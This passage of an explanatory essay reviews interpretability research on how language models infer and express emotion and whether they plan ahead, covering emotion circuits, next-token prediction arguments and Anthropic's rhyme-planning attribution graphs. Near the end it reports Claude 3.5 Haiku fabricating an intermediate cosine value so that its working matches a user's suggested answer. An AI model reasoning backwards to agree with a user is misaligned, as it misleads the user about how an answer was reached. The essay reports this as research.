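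So when a model replies to the bereaved owner, a head may pick up the sadness of the message from its final full stop as well as from "died". This is a measured case of the key-value cache holding information that the visible token doesn't show. That information summarizes words already written, so it is not a plan for later ones.

### Which heads pick up an emotion

A useful reply has to distinguish grief from guilt, not just positive from negative emotions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied how ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters choose among 13 emotion labels. In each text, a person described an event that had made them feel a certain emotion. For instance, "A housemate came at me with a knife" is labeled "fear". Even people match the writer's own label only about half the time. Tak and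 colleagues therefore analyzed only cases that the model got right, at least 2,700 per model, so their study doesn't cover what happens when a model misreads someone.

Tak and colleagues describe their smallest model, the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, in most detail. A linear probe at the last token became more accurate up to layer 10 and hardly improved afterwards. For a causal test, they took two events with different emotions and copied the output of attention units (all the heads of one layer together) from the first event's run into the second's. The model's answer switched to the first event's emotion most often when the copied units came from layers 9 to 11. Copying MLP outputs worked best in slightly later layers. Switching off the attention units in layers 9 to 11 also did the most damage, while removing every attention unit after a certain layer made no difference to the answer.

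The attention patterns fit this account. In early layers, the last token attended mostly to tokens that matter for syntax. Layer 9 was the first where it favored emotionally important words in the description of the event. Tak and colleagues suggest that a few middle layers collect the emotional information from earlier tokens, and that the MLPs just after them process it. A similarly worded task about syntax depended on the final layers instead, so the middle layers are not equally important for every task.

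Tak and colleagues also used appraisal theory from psychology, which holds that emotions follow from how a person evaluates a situation, such as how pleasant it is and who caused it. The people who described the events had rated them on such questions, so the researchers could fit a direction to each rating. Adding the direction for "someone else is responsible" at layer 9 made the model answer "anger" more often, and subtracting it produced more "guilt". Both emotions are unpleasant, so a single scale from bad to good could not explain the difference. The same change had no effect in late layers and gave no sensible pattern in early ones.

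Tak and colleagues patched whole attention units, so their results don't identify individual heads. Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, published this October, went through the heads one at a time. They wrote 600 pairs of prompts such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and "I received a rotten cake. I feel". For each pair they ran the model on the rotten cake but gave one head, at the last token, the output it had produced for the delicious one. They scored the head by how much of the original difference came back:

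$$m = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{rotten}}}{L_{\text{delicious}} - L_{\text{rotten}}}$$

Here $L$ is the logit of the emotion word that suits the delicious cake minus the logit of the word that suits the rotten one. If $L$ is 3 for the delicious cake, −1 for the rotten one and 1 after patching one head, then $m$ is 0.5, and that head restores half the difference. The threshold for a candidate was only 0.05, so a head could qualify by restoring about 5% of the difference. Tang and colleagues then kept the candidates that attended most to content words in ordinary dialogues. This left 4 heads in Gemma 3 4B, 10 in Qwen3 4B and 20 in Llama 3 8B, out of hundreds in each model.

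Among the content words these heads attended to most, emotion words were 1.37 to 1.58 times as common as in the whole turn of dialogue. For randomly chosen heads, the ratio was between 1.06 and 1.37. The selected heads are therefore more specialized, but other heads also respond to emotion words.

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention by Tang and colleagues, who added 6 to 10 points to the pre-softmax attention scores of the content words that each selected head already favored. Even a 6-point increase multiplies a word's weight relative to unboosted words by about 400. On long conversations in which the emotional clue might come many turns before the question, Gemma's accuracy at naming the emotion rose from 50.3% to 59.6%, and Qwen and Llama gained about 3 percentage points each. Boosting random heads in the same layers didn't help any of the three models, and Gemma's accuracy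 fell to about 42%.

The models sometimes failed because too little of the clue in the conversation reached the position where they gave their answer. More attention did not fix every error, however. In Gemma, doubling the boost corrected only 4.5% of the cases that had stayed wrong, and in the other two models fewer than 1%.

Naming an emotion is still a different task from writing in one. To answer the bereaved dog owner well, a model has to detect the owner's grief and write gently, rather than write as if it were grieving too.

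### A circuit for writing in an emotion

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied how a model writes emotional text. They used 480 short event descriptions containing no emotion words. These came from 20 neutral situations in each of eight areas of everyday life, with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome for each situation. In one example, a person submits a weekly report, and the manager praises it, notes it or asks for it to be redone. Llama 3.2 3B had to reply to each event in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn, whether or not the emotion suited the event, so it might have to respond angrily to news of a successful product launch.

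To extract a direction for each emotion, Wang and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token before each successful reply. They then subtracted the average over the six emotional versions of the same event, which removes whatever the versions have in common, such as the manager and the report. Averaging the remainders over all events gives the direction. Apart from a further centering step, the calculation at each layer is

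$$d_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_{n,e} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'} h_{n,e'}\right), \qquad v_e = \frac{d_e}{\lVert d_e \rVert}$$

where $h_{n,e}$ is the hidden state for event $n$ and emotion $e$. In plots of the unprocessed hidden states, the six emotions began to form separate clusters at layer 9 of 28. By layer 12, anger lay close to disgust and sadness close to fear, while happiness and surprise stood more apart.

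The events contain no emotion words, but the instructions in the prompts do, as in "Always reply in anger", so a direction could represent that word rather than a tone. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the instruction and adding the direction to the hidden state at the last token of the user's message, in layers 11 to 20. On 480 new events, 91.22% of the replies had the intended emotion. The directions can therefore produce a tone without the word, though least reliably for surprise, at 67.71%.

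Wang and colleagues looked for the components that write along these directions. They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying its activity by how strongly its output points along $v_e$. They scored each attention head by setting its output to zero and measuring how far the hidden state moved back along $v_e$. Ablating the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the emotion score, and ablating more had a diminishing effect. Attention heads showed the same pattern, with a handful per layer causing the steep drop. The researchers then removed the instruction and added the activity typical of an emotion to the top neurons or heads, which sharply raised the score. Changing randomly chosen components had little effect in either experiment.

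Wang and colleagues finally combined the components into one circuit per emotion. They nudged each of the model's 56 attention and MLP sublayers to see how strongly it affected the final hidden state, then selected a fixed total of components, averaging ten per sublayer, with more from the influential sublayers. When they activated these circuits without any instruction, 99.65% of the replies had the intended emotion.

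The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many more heads (0.454). Wang and colleagues conclude that the MLPs contain separate machinery for each emotion, while attention provides shared pathways that spread emotional context through the model. This is plausible and would fit the division of labor that Tak and colleagues describe. But the two numbers are not directly comparable, because each layer of Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 neurons and only 24 heads, so heads overlap more by chance. Two random sets of ten heads from a layer would share about four, an overlap of 0.42 (or 0.26 as a fraction of all the heads in either set), while two random sets of ten neurons would share almost none. By this rough calculation, the overlap in heads is somewhat higher than chance and the overlap in neurons is many times higher than chance, so the figures are weak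 evidence for shared attention pathways.

### How well the circuits hold up

Using the circuit to control tone succeeded in 99.65% of cases, while simply instructing Llama to reply in the emotion worked in 98.96%. With six emotions and 480 events, that is 10 failures compared with 30. The circuit is interesting mainly because it works without an instruction, which is evidence about how the model produces the tone.

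The scoring was also lenient. GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model that had generated the events, judged whether the style of each reply matched a named emotion. Wang and colleagues checked its judgments by hand, but a judge told to look for anger will probably accept more replies than one that must pick the emotion from a list. The instructions limited replies to two sentences, so the experiment didn't test whether the tone would last through a longer answer.

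The ablation results have a different weakness. Wang and colleagues chose neurons and heads because they push the hidden state along an emotion direction, then removed them and measured the effect along the same direction. Testing on new events guards against chance findings, but it doesn't show that the text became less angry or sad. The evidence about the text comes from steering and the complete circuits.

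The results for Qwen2.5 7B, the second model tested, are the most serious problem for the general claim. The table gives the share of replies that matched the intended emotion on the new events, averaged over the six emotions.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 98.96% | 91.7% |
| Steering with the emotion direction | 91.22% | 32.5% |
| Activating the circuit | 99.65% | 66.18% (at double strength) |

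Steering Qwen towards happiness or surprise worked in more than 92% of cases, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust all stayed below 5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. Yet the same model replied angrily in 95.83% of cases when prompted to, so the training had not removed its ability to write angry text. The low rates may instead be because settings that suit Llama don't suit Qwen. The circuits worked better than steering, but they still produced anger only 18% of the time. They produced sadness far more often when the event already suited it, at 96% after bad events and 32% after good ones.

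The evidence for emotion heads is also weaker in Qwen when compared with random controls. Ablating one random head per layer lowered the emotion score by 129 points on average, while ablating the top-ranked head lowered it by 62 to 153 points, depending on the emotion. For neurons, removing 128 random ones per layer lowered the score by about 10 points, while removing the top 128 lowered it by at least 549. There is therefore good evidence that Qwen has neurons that write along the emotion directions, but little evidence that it has special emotion heads.

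### Co-occurring words or an internal variable

Wang and colleagues argue that emotional expression in these models depends on more than which words tend to occur together. In the strong version of the view they reject, "died" makes "sad" more likely, "sad" makes "sorry" more likely, and nothing inside the model represents the tone itself.

The negation results are hard to reconcile with that version, because "fail" and "doubt" end up on the positive side when the sentence negates them. The comma results are also hard to reconcile with it, because a comma goes with no particular emotion, yet removing the sentiment direction at commas makes the model worse at judging a review. In Llama, a single direction made replies to hundreds of different events angry, including events that would normally call for congratulations.

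These findings support an internal variable in the modest sense that the model computes a value from the text and stores it at certain positions, later components use it, and changing it changes the words that follow. Sofroniew and colleagues also found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the evidence extends beyond small open models. But the variable rarely accounts for the whole effect. In GPT-2's nine-head circuit, patching the sentiment direction at the adjective and verb reversed 58% of predictions, while patching all the hidden information there reversed 97%.

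Word co-occurrence is still the most likely source of the variable. Radford and colleagues' network learned it just from predicting the next character in reviews, probably because one number that represents an angry tone helps to predict thousands of different words. Wang and colleagues go too far when they suggest that emotions in these models are more than reflections of the training data, because a model can learn an internal variable from patterns in text alone.

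## The case that fluent text needs no plan

The emotion directions in Llama and other models represent a tone rather than upcoming words. If fluent text needs no plan, a model doesn't have to represent upcoming words.

### How next-token probabilities make up a whole text

The mathematical argument for this view rests on the chain rule of probability. For any text of $n$ tokens,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

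*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, derives next-token prediction from this identity, which is exact and holds for every kind of text. Before criticizing the argument, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a program would produce whole texts exactly as often as they occur in reality if it knew every probability on the right-hand side and drew one token at a time.

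Suppose people responded to the death of a dog in only three ways: "I'm so sorry" 60% of the time, "I'm heartbroken for you" 30% of the time and "Oh no" 10% of the time. A program that picks "I'm" with probability 0.9 and then "so" with probability two-thirds will write "I'm so sorry" 60% of the time, as people do. It will never write "I'm no", because "no" has zero probability after "I'm".

The chain rule doesn't specify how a program computes these probabilities, and for some texts the program has to look ahead. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small Sudoku in which the row and column allow either 1 or 3 in the first blank cell. A later cell can only be 3, which leaves 1 for the first. If a model fills in the cells in order, the correct probability of 1 as its next token is 100%, but the model can only work this out by considering the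 later cell. A line of verse that has to end in a rhyme poses a similar problem, and researchers at Anthropic have reported that a model represents the rhyme word before it writes the line.

A model can write coherent text one token at a time, but it may still need to anticipate later text to predict well. How much it needs to anticipate depends on the text.

### How each phrase narrows the next

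Condolences may require very little. Take the reply "I'm so sorry for your loss. Losing a dog is so hard. What was he like?"

| Reply so far | Likely next words | What narrows the choice |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so | sorry | The owner's message mentions a death |
| I'm so sorry for your | loss | The words belong to a set phrase |
| … loss. Losing a | dog, pet, companion | The grammar calls for a noun, and the message was about a dog |
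| … a dog is so | hard, painful | The grammar calls for an adjective, and the topic is sad |
| … so hard. What was | he, she, his, her | The reply has expressed sympathy and begun a question about the dog |

People use a small stock of phrases to offer condolences, many of which also appear on printed cards. A model that has processed thousands of these messages can learn what usually comes next without representing how the reply will end.

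Most other text is fairly predictable too. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. Grammar, common word combinations and nearby content largely determine the rest. In a reply of eighty tokens, that would be about seven, and even those depend on text already written, not on text still to come.

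Writing one word at a time without a plan works as long as every likely opening has a good continuation. "I'm" and "Oh" can both lead to a kind reply, so it hardly matters which one the model samples. In Sudoku, by contrast, a wrong digit in the first cell makes a correct solution impossible. Condolences have few such dead ends, so a model could write them well with or without a plan, which makes them a poor test of whether models plan.

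### What a model can learn from correct earlier tokens

In pre-training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, not from its own earlier guesses, a method called teacher forcing. The words "sorry for your" are always in place when the model has to predict "loss", so it seems to have little reason to prepare for "loss" earlier.

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle to show how badly this can go wrong. Five branches lead from a start node, and each is a chain of four more randomly numbered nodes. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the start and the goal, which is the last node of one branch. The model has to write the path between them. For example, if the start is 7 and the goal is 52, the correct path might be 7, 31, 4, 18, 52.

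During training, the model already has 31 when it must predict 4, and the prompt contains only one connection that leads onward from 31. An attention head similar to an induction head can find that connection and copy the 4. The model can predict 18 and 52 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The method fails only for 31, because five connections lead onward from 7.

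A model could find 31 by working backwards from 52 to 18, then to 4 and then to 31. But once it has learned the trick, it predicts the three later nodes correctly, so they no longer produce loss from which it could learn the backward search. It would have to learn the whole search from the single token 31. With ten possible lookup rules for each of the three steps, there would be 1,000 combinations, and a combination with one wrong rule would do no better than one with three wrong rules.

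During training, a model that uses only the trick averages 80% accuracy on these four nodes, because it gets the last three right every time and the first 20% of the time. When it writes the path on its own, it guesses a branch and follows it to the end, so it reaches the goal only 20% of the time.

The experiments matched this prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy stayed close to chance, which is one divided by the number of branches. This was true of a pretrained GPT-2 and of Mamba, which doesn't use attention. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that branch almost every time, wherever it led. But models could learn to write the path backwards from the goal. On some easier graphs, they also learned to write it forwards if placeholders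 replaced the correct earlier nodes during training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) later reproduced the chance-level result on graphs of various sizes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem arises with fiction, though they admit that this is hard to test. In a novel that presents a conflict, then a backstory and then a resolution that uses the backstory, the author has to think of the backstory first. A model trained on such novels could learn to deduce the resolution from the pages before it and never learn to choose a backstory in advance. Its own stories would then have arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings.

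### How far the puzzle applies to language

The failure depends on details of the puzzle. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) kept teacher forcing and got small transformers to solve small versions. Hiding some of the earlier nodes at random was enough, as was training on paths of different lengths or naming a random node on the correct branch in place of the goal. When the named node is near the start, the model has a shorter version of the same search to solve, so it can learn the search in stages. None of these changes kept working as the graphs grew.

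Frydenlund also doubts that the puzzle is about planning. In one variant, the models learned to identify the first node of a branch but couldn't match it to the last node of the same branch, although matching them only requires following connections and involves no choice.

Nagarajan concedes in an *FAQ* about the paper that the striking failure requires paths that don't branch, whereas language branches constantly. He also expects models to solve the puzzle if the training data mixes graphs of varying complexity. He still argues, more modestly, that next-token training may waste data and computation even where it eventually succeeds.

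Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested a puzzle that branches at every step, so that the copying trick never works. On a star with two branches, ordinary training had stayed at 50% however much data they used. On the branching puzzle, accuracy improved with more data and with larger models. I take this as the best reply to the argument from teacher forcing, because it shows that next-token training can teach a model to look ahead when there is no easier way to predict the next token. (Errors on later tokens also adjust the computation at earlier positions, because later positions read from them.)

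### Training models to look ahead

Some researchers have changed the training so that it rewards lookahead directly. In multi-token prediction, a model has several output layers that predict the next $k$ tokens from the same hidden state. The loss at position $t$ is the average over these predictions:

$$L_t=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability from the $m$-th output layer. With $k=1$, this is ordinary training. When $k>1$, the model can't use the copying trick for the later tokens because the nodes just before them are missing. After training, Huang and colleagues used only the first output layer, so their models still wrote one token at a time.

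The latent lookahead method of Noci and colleagues also changes how the model generates text. At selected points, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as input instead of sampling a token. It repeats this several times before producing a visible token, and each resulting hidden state is trained to predict one of the upcoming tokens. These states can all attend to one another, so information about the third upcoming token can change the prediction of the first.

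| Task | Ordinary training | With lookahead | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star with two branches | 50% | 100% | Huang and colleagues |
| Logic puzzles (3-SAT) | 10.4% | 87.5% | Huang and colleagues |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 60.3% | 64.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 93.5% | Noci and colleagues |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 35.5% | Noci and colleagues |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 21.5% | Noci and colleagues |

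Huang and colleagues also examined a two-layer model on a small star graph. With multi-token training, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the node before the goal. Ordinary training had failed to produce this backward search.

Training a model to predict further ahead doesn't always help. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model trained to predict four tokens at once failed on a star-shaped graph with five branches, while a model trained to rank tokens by how soon they would appear solved every test case. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several multi-token methods made a model worse at predicting the next token. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) notes that better scores may also come from new shortcuts.

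The gains show that ordinary training can leave a network without a skill it could have learned. But the models were mostly small and trained from scratch on puzzles, so the results are weak evidence about a chat assistant. When Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead to OLMo 2, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, its scores on three reasoning benchmarks changed by between −1.0 and +2.8 percentage points. Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead implicitly. That would count against the no-plan view, but the method may instead be hard to add after pre-training. It also didn't help a small pretrained Qwen model with Sudoku, even though that model had plenty of room to improve.

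### Text without reference to meaning

The best-known skeptical description of language models comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper argues that a model strings together linguistic forms according to how they usually combine, without any reference to meaning, and that readers find the result coherent because they are used to text that somebody meant. By this account, the bereaved owner reads the sympathy into "I'm so sorry for your loss". Bender maintains this position in *The AI Con* (2025), where she and Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines".

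Bender and colleagues based their argument mainly on how these models are trained, not on measurements of hidden states. Those measurements count against a simple reading of their claim, since the sentiment direction in GPT-2 follows the meaning of "never fail" rather than the usual associations of "fail". Their deeper point was that a model's words don't refer to anything in the world, and the measurements don't refute that. But a system could lack meaning in that sense and still plan, just as a chess program can work out a sequence of moves without any concept of war.

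### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has argued that models which write token by token are bound to fail on long texts. If every token has an independent probability $e$ of being a mistake that the model can't repair, a text of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of staying correct is 45% for an 80-token reply and 0.7% for a 500-token text. LeCun called independence a strong assumption when he made the argument in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

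Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether mistakes in real systems are independent and beyond repair. Independence matters a great deal. Suppose a model writes 20 texts of 500 tokens each, and 19 contain no mistakes while the other contains 100. The average error rate is still 1%, but 95% of the texts are correct.

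Arbuzov and colleagues offer a different formula, in which $k$ key tokens have a high error rate and all the others a low one:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Unequal error rates don't solve the problem by themselves. LeCun's example implies an average of five mistakes in 500 tokens. If all five fall on 45 key tokens, each key token has an error rate of 11%, and the chance of a flawless text is about 0.5%, slightly lower than if the mistakes were spread evenly. The formula gives better results only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume this but haven't measured it. If key tokens made up 9% of a text at every length, the chance of a flawless text would still fall exponentially with length.

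A better objection is that mistakes can be repaired. A model that has written "your cat" can still correct itself in the next sentence, and Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a separate program could check the output and go back after a mistake. However, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors when their own earlier errors were in the context, and that asking them to check their work didn't fully solve this. Removing older turns from the context helped, at least on a task that didn't depend on them.

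The formula also assumes there is one correct text. That may be true of a long calculation, but many different replies would comfort the dog's owner, and most departures from any one of them are not mistakes. Long texts from current models stay coherent far more often than 0.7% of the time, which counts against LeCun's estimate but doesn't show whether the models plan or just adjust as they go.

LeCun's objection also concerns search. He told Annelies Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that language models can't search for an answer and "just produce an answer, a token". Brown University (2026) quotes him describing the alternative, a world model that predicts the result of an imagined action and can therefore be used for planning. A model that represents "sorry" two tokens early, without comparing it with other options, wouldn't meet that standard. LeCun could therefore be right that models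 don't search, even if they do represent words before producing them.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a model uses about the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the problem. Planning can require far more search than that, so they concluded that a model must be retrieving an approximate answer instead of working one out. They reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached their goal. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues extended their doubts to these models and warned against treating the intermediate text as a record of thinking.

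The Sudoku experiments partly support them. Noci and colleagues gave a small model extra "pause" tokens, which allow more computation before the answer but don't train the model to look ahead. This raised accuracy on 4×4 puzzles from 78% to 86%, so the fixed amount of computation had limited the model. The pause tokens made no difference on 9×9 puzzles, where only the trained lookahead helped. Adding layers helped little, and a 32-layer model solved 80% of the 4×4 puzzles.

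But a fixed amount of computation can still be a lot. Frydenlund has proved that the number of layers needed to trace a branch grows only with the logarithm of its length, so doubling the length adds a few layers. Later tokens can also reuse what the model computed at earlier positions. A fixed limit rules out open-ended search within a single run, but the model doesn't need such a search to choose "sorry" two tokens early or a rhyme for the end of a short line.

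## The case that models plan ahead without writing the plan down

Rhyming verse is a better test of planning than condolences. Only a few words make sense after "His hunger was like a starving", and if the writer hasn't thought about the rhyme by then, probably none of them will rhyme.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) made the planning view prominent. It used rhyme to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, plans ahead. The researchers gave Haiku the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise such a line by ignoring the rhyme until the last word and then picking one that fits both the sense and the sound. Or it could plan by representing possible last words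 before the line begins and writing towards one of them. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

Neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The Anthropic team therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's MLPs using features that are easier to label. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The training penalizes both inaccurate imitation and the use of many features at once. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token.

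Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For each prompt, the researchers then add error terms, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also copy the attention weights from Haiku's own run and keep them fixed. With these adjustments, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

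$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature, $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target, and $h_t$ is the target's total input. The target becomes active if this total exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, a feature for the sound "it" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "rabbit" feature, while a "carrot" feature has an activity of 1 and a weight of 0.5 to the same target. They contribute 3 and 0.5, so most of the "rabbit" feature's total input of 3.5 comes from the sound. The contributions add up this way only if the attention weights are held fixed, because those weights normally depend on the features too.

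An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and these direct effects as links. The researchers start from one output word, trace its causes backwards and delete whatever has little influence on it. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces how much of the behavior the graph explains by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues change the features' contributions in Haiku and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a "Texas" step in between. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability.

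### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

For the couplet, they traced the word "rabbit" back and found that an important part of the computation happened at the line break, which is a token of its own. The main path runs as follows:

1. The word "it" at the end of the first line activates features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line.
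3. At "starving", this earlier activity helps to activate features that raise the logit of "rabbit".

The "rabbit" features are apparently the same ones that represent the word elsewhere, not special planning features. They are active only at the line break, so attention heads at later positions must read the information from there. Tigges and colleagues had found that commas can store a summary of the sentiment before them, and the line break in the couplet similarly stores information about a word the model has yet to write.

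Lindsey and colleagues tested this path by changing features at the line break. In one version of the test, they kept the words up to "starving" and measured the probabilities of what came next. In the other, they let Haiku write the whole second line and used 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each word ended it. The table gives the most frequent results.

| Change at the line break | After "His hunger was like a starving" | At the end of a newly written line |
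|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", add "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Replace the "it" rhyme with an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

In the middle column, the words before the ending are the same in every row, so any difference between rows must come from what the model stored at the line break. Suppressing the rhyme features alone reduced the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than a tenth of their usual activity, and Haiku then favored "jaguar" and "cobra", which fit the sense but not the rhyme.

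The right-hand column shows that the stored words don't settle the ending. The two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", ended 22% and 34% of the newly written lines, and a third ended in "it", as in "A tasty treat, he was gonna stab it". Suppressing "rabbit" lowered the share ending in "habit" to 26% and raised the share ending in "it". The words drawn at random along the way also affect the ending. If the model draws "like a starving", "rabbit" becomes by far the most likely ending. Representing several candidates makes sense because the model can't control the draw.

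### Whether "rabbit" shapes the words before it

Lindsey and colleagues built another graph, for the word "like", to test whether the "rabbit" stored at the line break affects the middle of the line as well as its last word. The same "rabbit" features appear in this graph. They activate features for comparisons that end in a noun, which make "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

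The "rabbit" features may partly represent the topic of the poem, since carrots suggest rabbits, but topic alone doesn't easily explain the experiments with "green". Several of the sampled lines do mention a rabbit early and end in something else, such as "A rabbit's most desired habit". If "green" had only become a topic, though, the word could have appeared anywhere in the line, but 73% of the lines ended in it, although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Haiku wrote "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green", for example, where the earlier words prepare for the last one.

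Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "rabbit" injected it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the published sample lines ends in "a timid hare", so the injected features seem to represent a meaning as well as a particular word. With 25 poems, the true rate could easily be 55% or 80%, but it is much higher than chance, since few of these poems would otherwise end in either word.

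### The two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, developed a general definition of planning from the couplet result. They argue that researchers had used "planning" too loosely, often for any case in which a probe could read future text from hidden states. For example, when a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the task requires no planning.

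Their definition concerns a model that has read $n$ tokens and represents some later word or concept $t$. It sets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$, so at least one other token comes in between.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context in which $t$ fits.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why forward planning is not enough. Suppose the model already represents "Austin" after reading "The capital of Texas", and removing this representation stops it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That satisfies the first condition. But the model also writes "is" in between, and "is" would be just as likely if the capital were Houston. Unless the "Austin" representation helps to produce "is", the model has only looked up a fact early.

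Meeting the second condition alone isn't enough to make something a plan. The direction for sadness in Llama changes the wording of a whole reply, but it doesn't cause any particular word to appear later, so it is a tone rather than a plan. "Rabbit" in the couplet meets both conditions. Suppressing it changes the last word even when the earlier words stay the same, and also changes the earlier words when the model is free to write them.

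This definition is strict. It suits the rhyme study well, which is unsurprising because Hanna and Ameisen say that Lindsey and colleagues inspired it, and Ameisen co-wrote both Anthropic papers. But the definition makes the planning view easier to refute, because a successful probe no longer counts as evidence for that view.

### Few poems and one closed model

A fair criticism is that most of the evidence comes from one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues largely concede this, calling their case studies "existence proofs" and saying that the selection is biased towards cases their tools can handle. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and could not tell whether the transcoder lacked features for the other planned words or Haiku doesn't always plan.

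The researchers also found one case of working backwards outside poetry. A user asks for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and says they got 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3, but Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and the graph shows that it got the 8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer to 1, 2 or 3, Haiku produced an intermediate value that led to the new answer. This looks like backward planning, but the prompt supplied the goal, whereas Haiku had to find "rabbit" itself.

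Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same model, but it did publish guidance for building the transcoders and code for displaying the graphs. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* rebuilt the method independently, and Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This work supports the method more than the claim about rhymes. Results on rhymes in other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports circuits similar to Haiku's, while Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets by Qwen-3 models.

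### An imperfect copy of the model

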